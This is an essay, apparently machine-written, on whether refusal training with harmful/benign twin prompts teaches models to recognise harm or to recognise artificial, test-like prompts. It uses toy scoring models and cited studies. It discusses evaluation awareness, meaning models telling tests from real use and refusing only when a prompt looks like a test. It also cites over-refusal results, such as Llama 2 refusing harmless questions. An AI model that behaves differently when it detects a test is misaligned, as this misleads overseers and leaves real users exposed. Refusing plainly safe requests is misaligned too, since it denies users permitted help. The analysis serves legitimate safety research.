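# Do harmful and benign twin prompts teach a model to recognise harm or to recognise a test?

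## Harmful and benign twin prompts, and the two things they could teach

Refusal training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to turn down some requests. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, including a request for help in hurting someone. Developers then fine-tune it: they collect prompts, attach to each one the response they want, and adjust the model's parameters until that response becomes the likely one. For refusal, the collection has two parts. Harmful prompts carry a refusal as their target, and benign prompts carry a helpful answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

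L = α · L(harmful prompts, refusals) + (1 − α) · L(benign prompts, answers)

Each term on the right measures how far the model is from producing that term's targets. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to the answers.

The training data pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal but doesn't mark which property of the prompt called for the refusal. Any property that the harmful prompts share and the benign ones lack will therefore predict equally well which prompts are refused.

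This has a familiar side effect, over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, and it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model fully refused 38% of their 250 plainly safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. The researchers attributed these refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

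Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful prompts teaches a model to associate refusal with the harmless details that make up most of those prompts, as well as with alarming words. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and a wish for step-by-step help. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts, then tested the model on the harmless remainders. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of them before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on harmful prompts alone. It still refused 71% when benign prompts had four times the weight of harmful ones. The same model refused 45% when GPT-4o reworded the remainders until most of the original detail had gone. Over-refusal is worst on prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones, so benign training prompts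 are most useful there.

A twin pair consists of a harmful prompt and a benign prompt made to resemble it. The model is trained to refuse the first and answer the second.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in language processing had used the same method some years earlier against a similar problem. Their models were passing tests by picking up on the habits of the people who wrote the test items. In SNLI, a standard dataset, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that a classifier that saw only the second sentence could get about 69% of the items right. The crowd workers who wrote those sentences had left clues to the label in their choice of words.

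As a remedy, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of edited reviews, where chance would give 50%. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of originals and 92.0% of edited reviews correctly. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on edited reviews when trained only on originals. Because the workers edited reviews in both directions, both the original and the edited sets contained positive and negative reviews, so a classifier could not use whether a review had been edited to predict its label.

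In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to testing. They asked the makers of a dataset to edit some of its test items slightly, so that the correct answer changed. The edits should "preserve whatever lexical/syntactic artifacts are present in the original example". If both versions carry the same accidental clue, a model that relies on the clue must get one of them wrong. Across ten datasets, performance on the edited items fell by as much as 25%. Gardner and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Levesque and colleagues (2011). They warn that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but passing one does not confirm that the boundary is right. This limit also applies to everything built on the idea since.

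XSTest applied contrast sets to refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions by hand, then minimally edited them to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. XSTest is a test suite, but a developer can build training pairs the same way.

### Four prompts about a filing cabinet

The researchers who edited SNLI sentences and film reviews worried about clues in the wording. In refusal data, whether anyone actually wanted what the prompt asks for could be another clue.

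| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Written for a dataset** | Explain how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal confidential documents. | Explain how to open a locked filing cabinet and retrieve your own documents. |
| **Typed by a real user** | my manager keeps the hr files in the grey cabinet by her desk, she's out til 2. how do i get it open so she can't tell? just want to see what they put about maria | key snapped off in my filing cabinet and my passport's in there, flying thursday. any way in without wrecking it? |

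The top row adapts an example from Xue and colleagues. The bottom row imitates how people type to a chatbot, so strictly speaking it is dataset writing too. Anyone who tries to write "realistic" prompts has the same problem.

The columns differ in harm, meaning whether fulfilling the request would do damage. That depends on whose cabinet it is and what happens once it opens, since the technique for opening the lock could be identical in all four cases.

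The rows differ in provenance, meaning whether a prompt came from a tester, a crowd worker, a language model or a real user. A model receives only the text, but the text often reveals its source. Artificiality here means the traits a prompt has because someone wrote it for a dataset and not to get something done. The top row shows several of these traits.

- It is a standalone imperative. "Explain how to" opens the prompt, and one sentence later the prompt is over.
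- The grammar is clean, with a capital at the start and a full stop at the end.
- The prompt names the harm outright. The person at the manager's desk would never write "steal" and has a reason that sounds fair enough to them. The benign version has a matching oddity in "your own documents". Xue and colleagues' version has the documents retrieved "legally and securely", which somebody with a snapped key would hardly think to add.
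- There is no history and no personal detail: no passport, no Thursday, no Maria.
- The prompt fills a slot in a policy. A tester who works down a list of prohibited categories writes some prompts for theft, some for weapons and some for fraud, and each lands squarely in its category. XSTest has this regularity by design, with ten types of safe prompt and 25 examples of each, every one a single English sentence.

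None of these proves where a prompt came from, since many real users type bare commands and a tester can fake a typo. Together, though, they provide statistical evidence of its origin. Harm and artificiality are still separate properties, because all four cells of the table can occur and knowing a prompt's column does not determine its row.

### Whether a model can pick up the marks

This matters only if models can tell the rows apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from evaluations and half from actual use. Each half contained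 equal numbers of ordinary chats and agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools. Nine models judged every transcript, using five differently worded questions.

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. Chat transcripts were harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77, according to The Decoder. The models' explanations cited formatting and synthetic web pages, and those from the strongest models sometimes named the benchmark. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests.

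Later papers quote two human scores from this study, 0.819 and 0.92, for different sets of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.819 for human annotators on the chat transcripts alone, in line with The Decoder's 0.81 for chat. It also lists 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on those transcripts, a little above The Decoder's range. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) cites about 0.92 for humans and 0.83 for models. Since 0.83 is the overall model score, 0.92 is almost certainly the human score on the whole collection. It also lies between the human scores for chat and agentic transcripts (0.996), as an overall score should. The chat scores are the ones to use for prompts like the four above, and they show that both people and models have a real but imperfect ability to recognise tests.

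More recent models do better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 new transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model scoring highest in each of the three commercial families. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 in 2025 but 0.76 here), so the trend within families is the safer evidence. The ability is weaker in smaller open-weight models, though 24 of the 37 that Nayan and colleagues ran on the chat transcripts still beat chance.

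Li and colleagues' collection includes StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, so one of their results bears directly on refusal data. When asked about the motive behind the StrongREJECT transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged about nine in ten to be evaluations, and this was its lowest score on any question about any benchmark. That model would very probably recognise the top-left prompt in the table as a test.

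One reason for caution is that these studies show a model whole transcripts, including the replies. Li and colleagues traced 11.25% of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts to which model had produced the replies, so some of the signal lies outside the user's prompt. Devbunova's results are a stronger reason. She trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate exam-style benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes then labelled none of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, as evaluation. They had learned to recognise the format of multiple-choice questions and maths problems, which a bare demand for something dangerous doesn't share. So there may be no single "test" signal for a model to pick up. The filing-cabinet prompts have different telltale features from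 exam questions, and a probe trained to detect one set can miss the other.

A model that can sort artificial transcripts from real ones when asked also doesn't necessarily use that difference when deciding whether to refuse. But fine-tuning strengthens whatever helps predict the targets, and this evidence suggests that it could strengthen the model's reliance on signs of artificiality.

### Two rules that fit the same data

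Suppose a developer trains a model on only two cells of the table: harmful prompts from testers, paired with refusals, and benign prompts from real users, paired with answers. The model might learn either of two rules.

1. Refuse if the request is harmful.
2. Refuse if the prompt looks artificial.

Both rules refuse the top-left prompt and answer the bottom-right one, so they give the same output on every training example and have the same loss L. Ten times as much data from those two cells would not distinguish them. The rules differ only on the two cells the developer left out, where the second rule refuses someone's neatly phrased question about their own cabinet and tells the employee how to get into the manager's. The second rule relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about.

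A trained model may combine the two rules. It may have a harm feature, which responds to whether fulfilling the request would do damage, and a test-likeness feature, which responds to artificiality or other signs of a test, and its refusals may depend on both in some proportion. A set of twin prompts can rule out some of these mixtures, but it cannot distinguish between others if it lacks the prompts on which they would produce different responses.

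The usual checks can miss a model that has learned the second rule. To test whether a model refuses harm, a developer will typically run a benchmark of harmful requests, and if testers wrote them, this model will refuse them all. To check for over-refusal, the developer might replay ordinary user traffic, which the model will answer. Both scores will be perfect. XSTest would catch this model, because the safe questions in XSTest are as artificial as the unsafe ones and the model would refuse them too. But XSTest contains no harmful requests from real users, which are the requests that refusal training is for.

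## What a pair by one author holds constant, and what it lets through

The simplest way to stop artificiality from predicting refusal is to use one-author pairs, which are twin pairs in which the same person or team writes both prompts. In the filing-cabinet example, the tester who writes the request to steal documents also writes the request to retrieve one's own. Both prompts look artificial, so a model cannot use artificiality to tell them apart.

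That does not settle how a model responds to artificiality after training on such pairs, or what else differs between the two prompts. A very small model is enough to answer the first question and most of the second.

### A refusal score with three numbers

Describe each prompt by two numbers. Let h be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let a be 1 if the prompt looks artificial and 0 if it does not. The refusal score is

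score = b + w_h·h + w_a·a

The model refuses when the score is positive and answers when it is negative. The weight w_h sets how strongly harm pushes towards refusal, and w_a does the same for artificiality. The intercept b is the score of a harmless prompt from a real user, for which h and a are both 0. A language model has many more features, and h and a stand in for its harm and test-likeness features.

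Many choices of b, w_h and w_a will classify a given training set perfectly. One way to choose among them is the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest b² + w_h² + w_a² of all the weights that score every harmful training prompt at least +1 and every benign one at most −1. The 1 only sets the scale. Minimising the weights for a fixed margin (the distance from zero to the nearest score) is equivalent to maximising the margin for weights of a fixed size.

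Gradient descent drifts towards this rule without anyone imposing it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear models and for losses such as the logistic loss, which shrinks towards zero as an example moves further onto the correct side but never reaches zero. Once every example is on the correct side, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss a little more, so the weights grow without limit while their proportions settle down. The loss on each example falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary, so the closest examples supply almost all of the remaining gradient, and each step mainly moves the boundary away from them. In the limit, the weights have the same proportions as the maximum-margin solution, whatever their starting values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning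 theory, still presents this as a canonical example of how an optimiser picks one solution out of many.

The theorem describes language models only loosely. Soudry and colleagues show that the gap to the maximum-margin direction closes extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps, and that the popular optimiser Adam can settle on a different solution. For deep networks they prove only restricted cases, such as training a single layer. *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li (2020) with an extension to homogeneous deep networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Fine-tuning a large model for a few passes satisfies none of these conditions exactly, so the maximum-margin solution is best read as the rule that the training data favours when nothing else interferes.

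### Why artificiality cancels

Both members of a one-author pair have a = 1. The harmful member has h = 1, so its score is b + w_h + w_a, while the benign member has h = 0, so its score is b + w_a. The difference between the two scores is w_h.

Suppose a developer trains only on that difference, for instance by penalising the model whenever the harmful prompt doesn't score higher than its twin. Raising w_a, the weight on artificiality, raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change. The gradient on w_a is therefore zero, and if w_a starts at zero, training leaves it there.

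*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) presents a method for training a network on the difference between the two members of an edited pair. The vector from one member to the other serves as a target for the network's gradient, which is the direction in which changing the input most affects the output. The method improved results on data unlike the training data in four tasks, including sentiment analysis.

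Researchers use the same subtraction to find a direction that represents harm in a model's activations. They average the activations over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over many benign ones. If each activation is roughly a common base plus h times a harm vector plus a times an artificiality vector, where h and a are the prompt's levels of harm and artificiality, the base cancels. The artificiality vector also cancels if the two sets of prompts look equally artificial on average, even if individual prompts vary.

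The harm vector and the artificiality vector may not be at right angles. If they aren't, a prompt's position along the harm direction will still shift with how artificial it looks, even though artificiality played no part in finding that direction.

### Artificiality as a second intercept

Ordinary refusal training doesn't take differences. The loss L from the previous section adds up a separate term for every prompt, so the developer asks for a high score on each harmful prompt and a low one on each benign prompt. For one-author pairs the requirements are

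b + w_h + w_a ≥ 1

b + w_a ≤ −1

Together they force w_h to be at least 2. They also fix b + w_a at −1 in the solution with the smallest sum of squares, because a lower b + w_a would need a larger w_h. They don't determine how b and w_a divide that −1, but an equal split gives the smallest sum of squares, 0.25 + 0.25. The result is w_h = 2 and b = w_a = −0.5.

So artificiality does receive a negative weight. Every prompt in the training set is artificial, so a is always 1 and the model can't distinguish it from the constant feature that carries the intercept. In effect, the model has two intercepts, one of which contributes nothing on real users' prompts because a is 0 there.

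A harmful request from a real user scores −0.5 + 2 = +1.5, so the model refuses it by a wider margin than it refuses the testers' harmful prompts. A harmless request from a real user scores −0.5, so the model answers it, but by half the margin it has on the testers' benign prompts. If harm h can take any value between 0 and 1, the model refuses an artificial prompt once h passes 0.5 and a real one once h passes 0.25. Any errors in this small model are therefore over-refusals of borderline requests from real users.

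The size of the effect depends on whether the sum being minimised includes the square of the intercept, b². The standard maximum-margin classifier, the support vector machine, leaves it out, so b takes the whole −1 and w_a is 0. A large network probably lies somewhere in between, since it has many features that are constant across the training data. If nine such features shared the −1 equally with a, each of the ten would take −0.1. A test-likeness feature with unusually strong activations would take more than an equal share. In all these cases the model still refuses the real harmful request and answers the real harmless one.

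The effect also depends on a being 1 in every pair. Kaushik and colleagues studied film reviews in which the equivalent features varied between pairs. Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews had learned that "horror" predicted a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. Crowd workers left such words in place when they reversed a review's verdict, so each word appeared with both verdicts and was no longer predictive for classifiers trained on both versions. Those classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, on one example at a time. The pairs without "horror" determined the intercept, so the word had nothing to add. If some pairs had a = 0, artificiality would also have nothing to add, and the solution would be b = −1, w_h = 2 and w_a = 0.

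A model cannot learn artificiality from the contrast within one-author pairs, in the sense that *a* does not separate the two classes. The model can still use *a*, as the −0.5 shows, and these pairs don't necessarily remove a weight it acquired earlier.

Suppose earlier training has taught a model to refuse anything that looks artificial, with w_a = 4 and both w_h and b at 0. The developer now trains it on one-author pairs. Because a is 1 in every example, each step of gradient descent changes w_a and b by the same amount, so w_a stays exactly 4 above b throughout training. If the developer stops when the harmful prompts score about +1 and the benign ones about −1, then w_h ≈ 2, w_a ≈ 1.5 and b ≈ −2.5.

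| Prompt | Score with no earlier weight on a | Score with an earlier weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, written for a dataset | +1 | +1 |
| Benign, written for a dataset | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful, from a real user | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Benign, from a real user | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The two models behave identically on every prompt the testers wrote, but only one refuses the employee who wants to get into her manager's cabinet. The other refuses only if a request is harmful and also looks artificial. A later section discusses this conjunction rule.

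More training would help. If the pairs score +S and −S, the real harmful request scores 1.5·S − 2, which is positive once S passes 4/3. But a stronger earlier weight would need a larger S, and S grows only with the logarithm of training time. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, would also narrow the gap between w_a and b. So one-author pairs can dilute an existing reliance on artificiality, but they contain no example that contradicts it. Mixed-source pairs, in which testers write the harmful member and real users supply the benign one, are an obvious way for a model to acquire that reliance. The next section works through that case with the same three numbers.

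### Everything else the edit changed

Two twins differ in harmfulness and in anything else the editor changed. An edit trace is a mark that editing leaves on only one of the twins. The cancellation argument does not apply to edit traces, because the twins do not share them.

A third feature, e, can represent a trace of editing. It equals 1 if the prompt contains some mark that editors leave on benign twins, such as the word "legally". The harmful member then has h = 1 and e = 0, and the benign member has h = 0 and e = 1. The maximum-margin solution is w_h = 1 and w_e = −1, with b and w_a both at 0, so the model relies equally on harm and on the mark.

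This rule fails on two kinds of request outside the training set. A harmful request that includes the word "legally" scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is on the boundary between refusing and answering. A harmless request without the word also scores 0, and most harmless requests from real users don't include it.

In the theoretical limit, a single clean pair would fix this, because a benign prompt without the mark has to reach −1 unaided, which pushes w_h back up to 2 and w_e to 0. In a finite training run, though, if the mark appears in most pairs, say nineteen out of twenty, relying on it lowers the loss quickly, and the exceptions have little effect until late in training.

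The filing-cabinet pair that Xue and colleagues print shows how many differences in wording one short edit can introduce. GPT-4o had instructions to change only what was needed to remove the harm. It replaced "break into" with "access" and "steal" with "retrieve", removed "locked" and "sensitive", and added "legally and securely" at the end.

Some of these differences concern harm and some do not. Removing "locked" makes the request sound more innocent, but people often get locked out of their own cabinets. A model that learns from this pair to associate "locked" with refusal will be worse at helping the traveller whose key snapped. The reassurance at the end has the opposite fault, since a thief can type "legally" too.

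The order in which a pair is written matters because it determines which prompt may show traces of editing. Xue and colleagues always rewrote harmful prompts into benign ones, so every edited prompt in their data is benign. In XSTest, safe prompts were edited into unsafe ones, so any traces are on the unsafe side. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether BERT could detect such editing. It distinguished original film reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but on the shorter SNLI sentences it did about as well as always choosing the more common class. Detectable edits did little harm in the film reviews because the edits were made in both directions, so a revised review could have either label. In a refusal dataset edited in only one direction, a model that can tell a prompt was edited can infer its label from that alone.

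Editing can also leave a trace in a prompt's length, which is easy to overlook. The two filing-cabinet prompts happen to have 17 words each, because GPT-4o dropped a few words and added three. An editor who only adds explanations and assurances will produce benign prompts that are consistently longer than the harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report that a model tends to write short prompts when it generates harmful requests freely. To counter this in their main harmful set, they draw a target length for each prompt from four ranges.

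A machine editor also adds its own style. In Xue and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's phrasing occurs only in the benign prompts, so the pairs do not strictly have one author, though each benign prompt keeps most of its twin's wording. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a filter, submitting each edited prompt to it and redoing the edit if it refused to answer. This keeps harmful material out of the benign set, but it probably also favours obviously harmless prompts over the ambiguous ones that real users send.

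López-Ávila and colleagues avoid part of this problem. In their work on political persuasion, they want a model to refuse requests for manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. From a harmful prompt, their generator writes a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart. Both carry the generator's style, so that style cancels out, as artificiality does. The two prompts can still differ in length, which the researchers don't equalise, and in any reassurance that the generator adds only to the benign one.

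### What happened when researchers trained on edited pairs

Language researchers call training sets with edited pairs "counterfactually augmented data" and have tested them for years on tasks other than refusal, mostly with classifiers far smaller than today's language models. Their results bear on two questions that arise from the scoring model: whether the cancellation helps on new kinds of text, and how much damage the edits do.

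Early results favoured training on edited pairs. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on 1,700 film reviews plus an edited version of each, and compared them with the same classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews. They tested both on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. The classifiers trained on pairs did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons and were less than a point worse in the other. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets, and a small neural network's rose from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews.

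Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a reason using a linear model with one feature that causes the label and another that is only correlated with it. If the causal feature is measured perfectly, the model gives the correlated feature no weight. When the measurement is noisy, the correlated feature helps recover the lost information, and its weight grows with the noise. Editing the causal feature by hand breaks the link between the two features, so the second stops being useful even when the first is measured poorly.

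This matters for refusal because harm is hard to identify from a prompt. The text may not mention who owns the cabinet, for example. A model that detects harm poorly can classify prompts more accurately by using any feature that correlates with harm. Artificiality correlates with harm when the harmful and benign prompts come from different sources, but not when one author writes both prompts in each pair, regardless of how well the model detects harm.

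The same researchers tested the idea by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the passages that people had identified as deciding the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's score by about 11 points on film reviews and nearly 29 on Yelp. Replacing words in the rest of the text lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The rest of each review had therefore helped the classifier on film reviews and slightly hurt its performance on Yelp.

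Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, repeated the comparison on sentiment, sexism and hate speech, keeping the training sets the same size. They report macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. When trained with edited pairs, BERT scored lower on text from the training source in all three tasks and higher on text from other sources. The largest gain was on sexism, from 0.56 to 0.66, and the other two gains were 0.02 and 0.03. One would expect this pattern if the model relied less on shortcuts that worked only in the original dataset.

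The benefit disappeared on SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on three sets: 1,700 original examples, those originals plus their edited versions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with sentences from many more sources. The combined set beat the originals alone but did no better than the ordinary set of the same size.

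Huang and colleagues attribute this to the edited set's lower variety. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of its twin. That repetition cancels out the artificiality the twins share, but it also means each new example adds less new material. If an edit takes as long as writing a fresh example, as earlier work had suggested, they see no obvious value in paying crowd workers for edits to use as training data, though they still recommend edited pairs for testing.

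This objection is weaker for refusal data. Huang and colleagues compared edited pairs with more data of the original kind, but in the two-cell refusal dataset described earlier, adding more of the original data would not help separate harm from artificiality. The finding on variety still applies, because a thousand near-copies are less varied than a thousand separate requests.

### Robust features that nobody edited

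Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that a label often depends on several features, but editors tend to change only one of them. The rest stay the same in both twins, so a model cannot tell from the pairs alone which unedited features affect the label and which are irrelevant.

They prove that, in a linear model, this can make training on edited pairs worse than training without them. The model makes larger errors on new data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

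To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. After training on edits that only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on further insertions, above the baseline's 74.9%. It scored below the baseline on pairs that differed by a replaced word (67.8% against 75.2%) or a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, transferred much better. With the total number of examples held fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers mixed in more types of edit.

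In the filing cabinet example, harm depends on who owns the documents, whether the person has permission, whether they mean to hide what they did, and what they will do afterwards. The edit by Xue and colleagues changes the verbs and adds an assurance, but neither version says whose cabinet it is. If a whole dataset switches prompts between harmful and benign by swapping verbs, a model can learn the verbs and nothing about ownership or concealment. The employee in the earlier table used none of those verbs, and the clearest sign of her intent is the phrase "so she can't tell". Pairs by one author keep artificiality out of the contrast by holding it constant, and any aspect of harm the author doesn't vary is left out for the same reason.

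Looser edits may help with this. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely than by replacing single words. Training on these rewrites gave better sentiment classification than training on minimal edits. In the scoring model, though, every extra change adds a feature that no longer cancels. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on rewrites from an earlier automatic method scored 5 to 16 points lower on Amazon reviews than one trained on human edits.

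Stronger pretraining also seems to reduce the benefit of edited pairs. In Joshi and He's comparison on MNLI, BERT did about equally well with edited pairs (60.2%) and ordinary data (59.7%), while RoBERTa did worse with edited pairs (70.0% against 73.8%). They suggest that a better pretrained model already picks up varied cues from ordinary examples, so it gains little when an edit highlights one of them. That would be a reason for caution about much larger models, but the evidence comes from two models and one task.

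### Edit traces that the models learned

The same experiments showed that models use edit traces. Crowd workers had often written SNLI's contradictions by adding a "not", and models had learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that training on edited pairs strengthened this association when it should have weakened it, because inserting a negation is also a convenient way to turn a true statement into a false one. On examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, RoBERTa scored 57.5% after ordinary training and 49.6% after training on edited pairs. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness by adding "and false is not true" to every sentence, which doesn't change whether the sentence is true.

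Sexism detection is the case closest to refusal, because crowd workers edited sexist posts into harmless ones and never the reverse. About 79% of the edits changed a word for gender. One example turns "Females should not commentate on sport" into the same sentence about AI. In such a pair, the word "females" distinguishes the sexist post from the acceptable one.

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, checked how training on edited pairs affects a model's classification of harmless posts that mention women or minorities. They trained BERT with and without the pairs, then tested it on posts containing gender or identity words and on HateCheck, a suite of test cases for hate-speech detectors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts the model flags, and the miss rate is the share of sexist or hateful posts it fails to flag.

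| Task and test set | False positives, without and with edited pairs | Misses, without and with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

In three of the four rows, the model flagged more harmless posts after training on edited pairs. Part of this is a general shift towards flagging, since the model also missed fewer bad posts. Its macro F1 improved every time. The kind of edit also mattered, as models trained only on edits to gender or identity words tended to have the highest false-positive rates, and mixing edit types reduced false positives.

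The last row shows the opposite pattern. Sen and colleagues found statements of affection for minorities among the cases that the model got right only after training on edited pairs. They point out that most of the hate-speech edits changed words that express feeling, such as praise or contempt, which may have taught the model to attend to attitude as well as to the group mentioned. The hate-speech editors also worked in both directions, unlike the sexism editors. With only two datasets, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

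A refusal dataset built by making harmful prompts harmless has the same structure as the sexism data. Any word the editors habitually delete, whether "females" or "locked", will become a marker of harmful prompts, and the model will tend to refuse innocent requests that contain it. Twin prompts are meant to fix this kind of over-refusal, but a careless set can cause it again with different words.

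## What is learned when harmful prompts are written and benign ones are real

A developer can build mixed-source pairs by searching chat logs for a harmless request that resembles each of the testers' harmful prompts. The match for the tester's command to break into a filing cabinet might be the message from the traveller whose key snapped.

Only the harmful prompt in such a pair looks artificial, so artificiality doesn't cancel out between the two. The scoring model from the previous section shows how training divides the weight between refusing harm and refusing whatever looks artificial.

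### Harm and artificiality always occur together

For the testers' prompts, h and a are both 1. For the real users' prompts, both are 0. The requirements are

b + w_h + w_a ≥ 1

b ≤ −1

The solution with the smallest sum of squares has b = −1, which leaves w_h + w_a = 2. Any weights with that sum classify every training prompt correctly. With w_h = 2 and w_a = 0, the model refuses based on harm alone, and with the weights swapped, it refuses based on artificiality alone. An even split gives the smallest sum of squares, so w_h = w_a = 1. Including b² in the sum makes no difference this time.

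The training data contains no harmful requests from real users and no benign requests written by testers. A harmful request from a real user scores −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, and a benign request written by a tester scores −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. Both are exactly on the boundary, so the model's decision depends on details that the three numbers don't represent.

Matching the pairs more closely on topic doesn't teach the model to separate harm from artificiality. Suppose the developer starts with unmatched prompts, and an alarming subject occurs only in the harmful ones. Harm, artificiality and subject then carry a weight of 2/3 each. A real harmful request on an alarming subject scores −1 + 4/3 = +1/3, so the model refuses it, but partly because of its subject. If the developer now finds real benign prompts on the same subjects, the model can no longer use the subject as a shortcut, and the score returns to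 0, a tie between refusing and answering. Topic matching is still worthwhile, because it moves a real user's harmless question about an alarming subject from −1/3 to −1, further from refusal.

### The more salient feature wins

The tie depends on h and a having the same range. Inside a network, one feature usually changes the activations more than another does, and the size of that change is the feature's salience. Suppose artificiality is twice as salient as harm, so that a is either 0 or 2. The first requirement becomes

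b + w_h + 2·w_a ≥ 1

and the solution is b = −1, w_h = 0.4 and w_a = 0.8. Each unit of weight on artificiality now moves the score twice as far as a unit on harm, so a solution that keeps the weights small relies on it more. Harmful and benign training prompts are 2 points apart. Artificiality supplies 1.6 of those points and harm supplies 0.4.

| Prompt | Equal salience | Artificiality twice as salient | Harm twice as salient |
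|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, written for a dataset | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Benign, from a real user | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful, from a real user | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Benign, written for a dataset | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

In the middle column, the model helps the employee who wants to get into her manager's cabinet and refuses a tester who asks about retrieving their own documents.

The factor of 2 is only an example, and the signs of the scores matter more than their exact values. If artificiality is s times as salient as harm, the real harmful request scores (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which is negative whenever s is above 1. At s = 1.1 the score is about −0.1, so the model answers.

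Several weak marks of artificiality can also add up. Four marks, each as salient as harm, have the same effect as one mark that is twice as salient. The filing-cabinet prompts had five such marks. But harm can also show up in several features, so we can't tell from the number of marks whether a real model relies more on harm or on artificiality.

Longer training doesn't correct the imbalance. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. On the harmful prompts, harm has a value of 1 and artificiality a value of 2, while both are 0 on the benign prompts. If both weights start at zero, w_a is therefore twice w_h at every step.

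Longer training can even spoil a model that started out well. A model that relies on harm alone, with b = −1, w_h = 2 and w_a = 0, refuses a real harmful request with a score of +1. If the developer trains it on mixed-source pairs in which a is 2, w_a again grows twice as fast as w_h. When the training prompts score +S and −S, the real harmful request scores (8 − 3·S)/5. This score falls below zero once S passes 8/3, though S grows only slowly.

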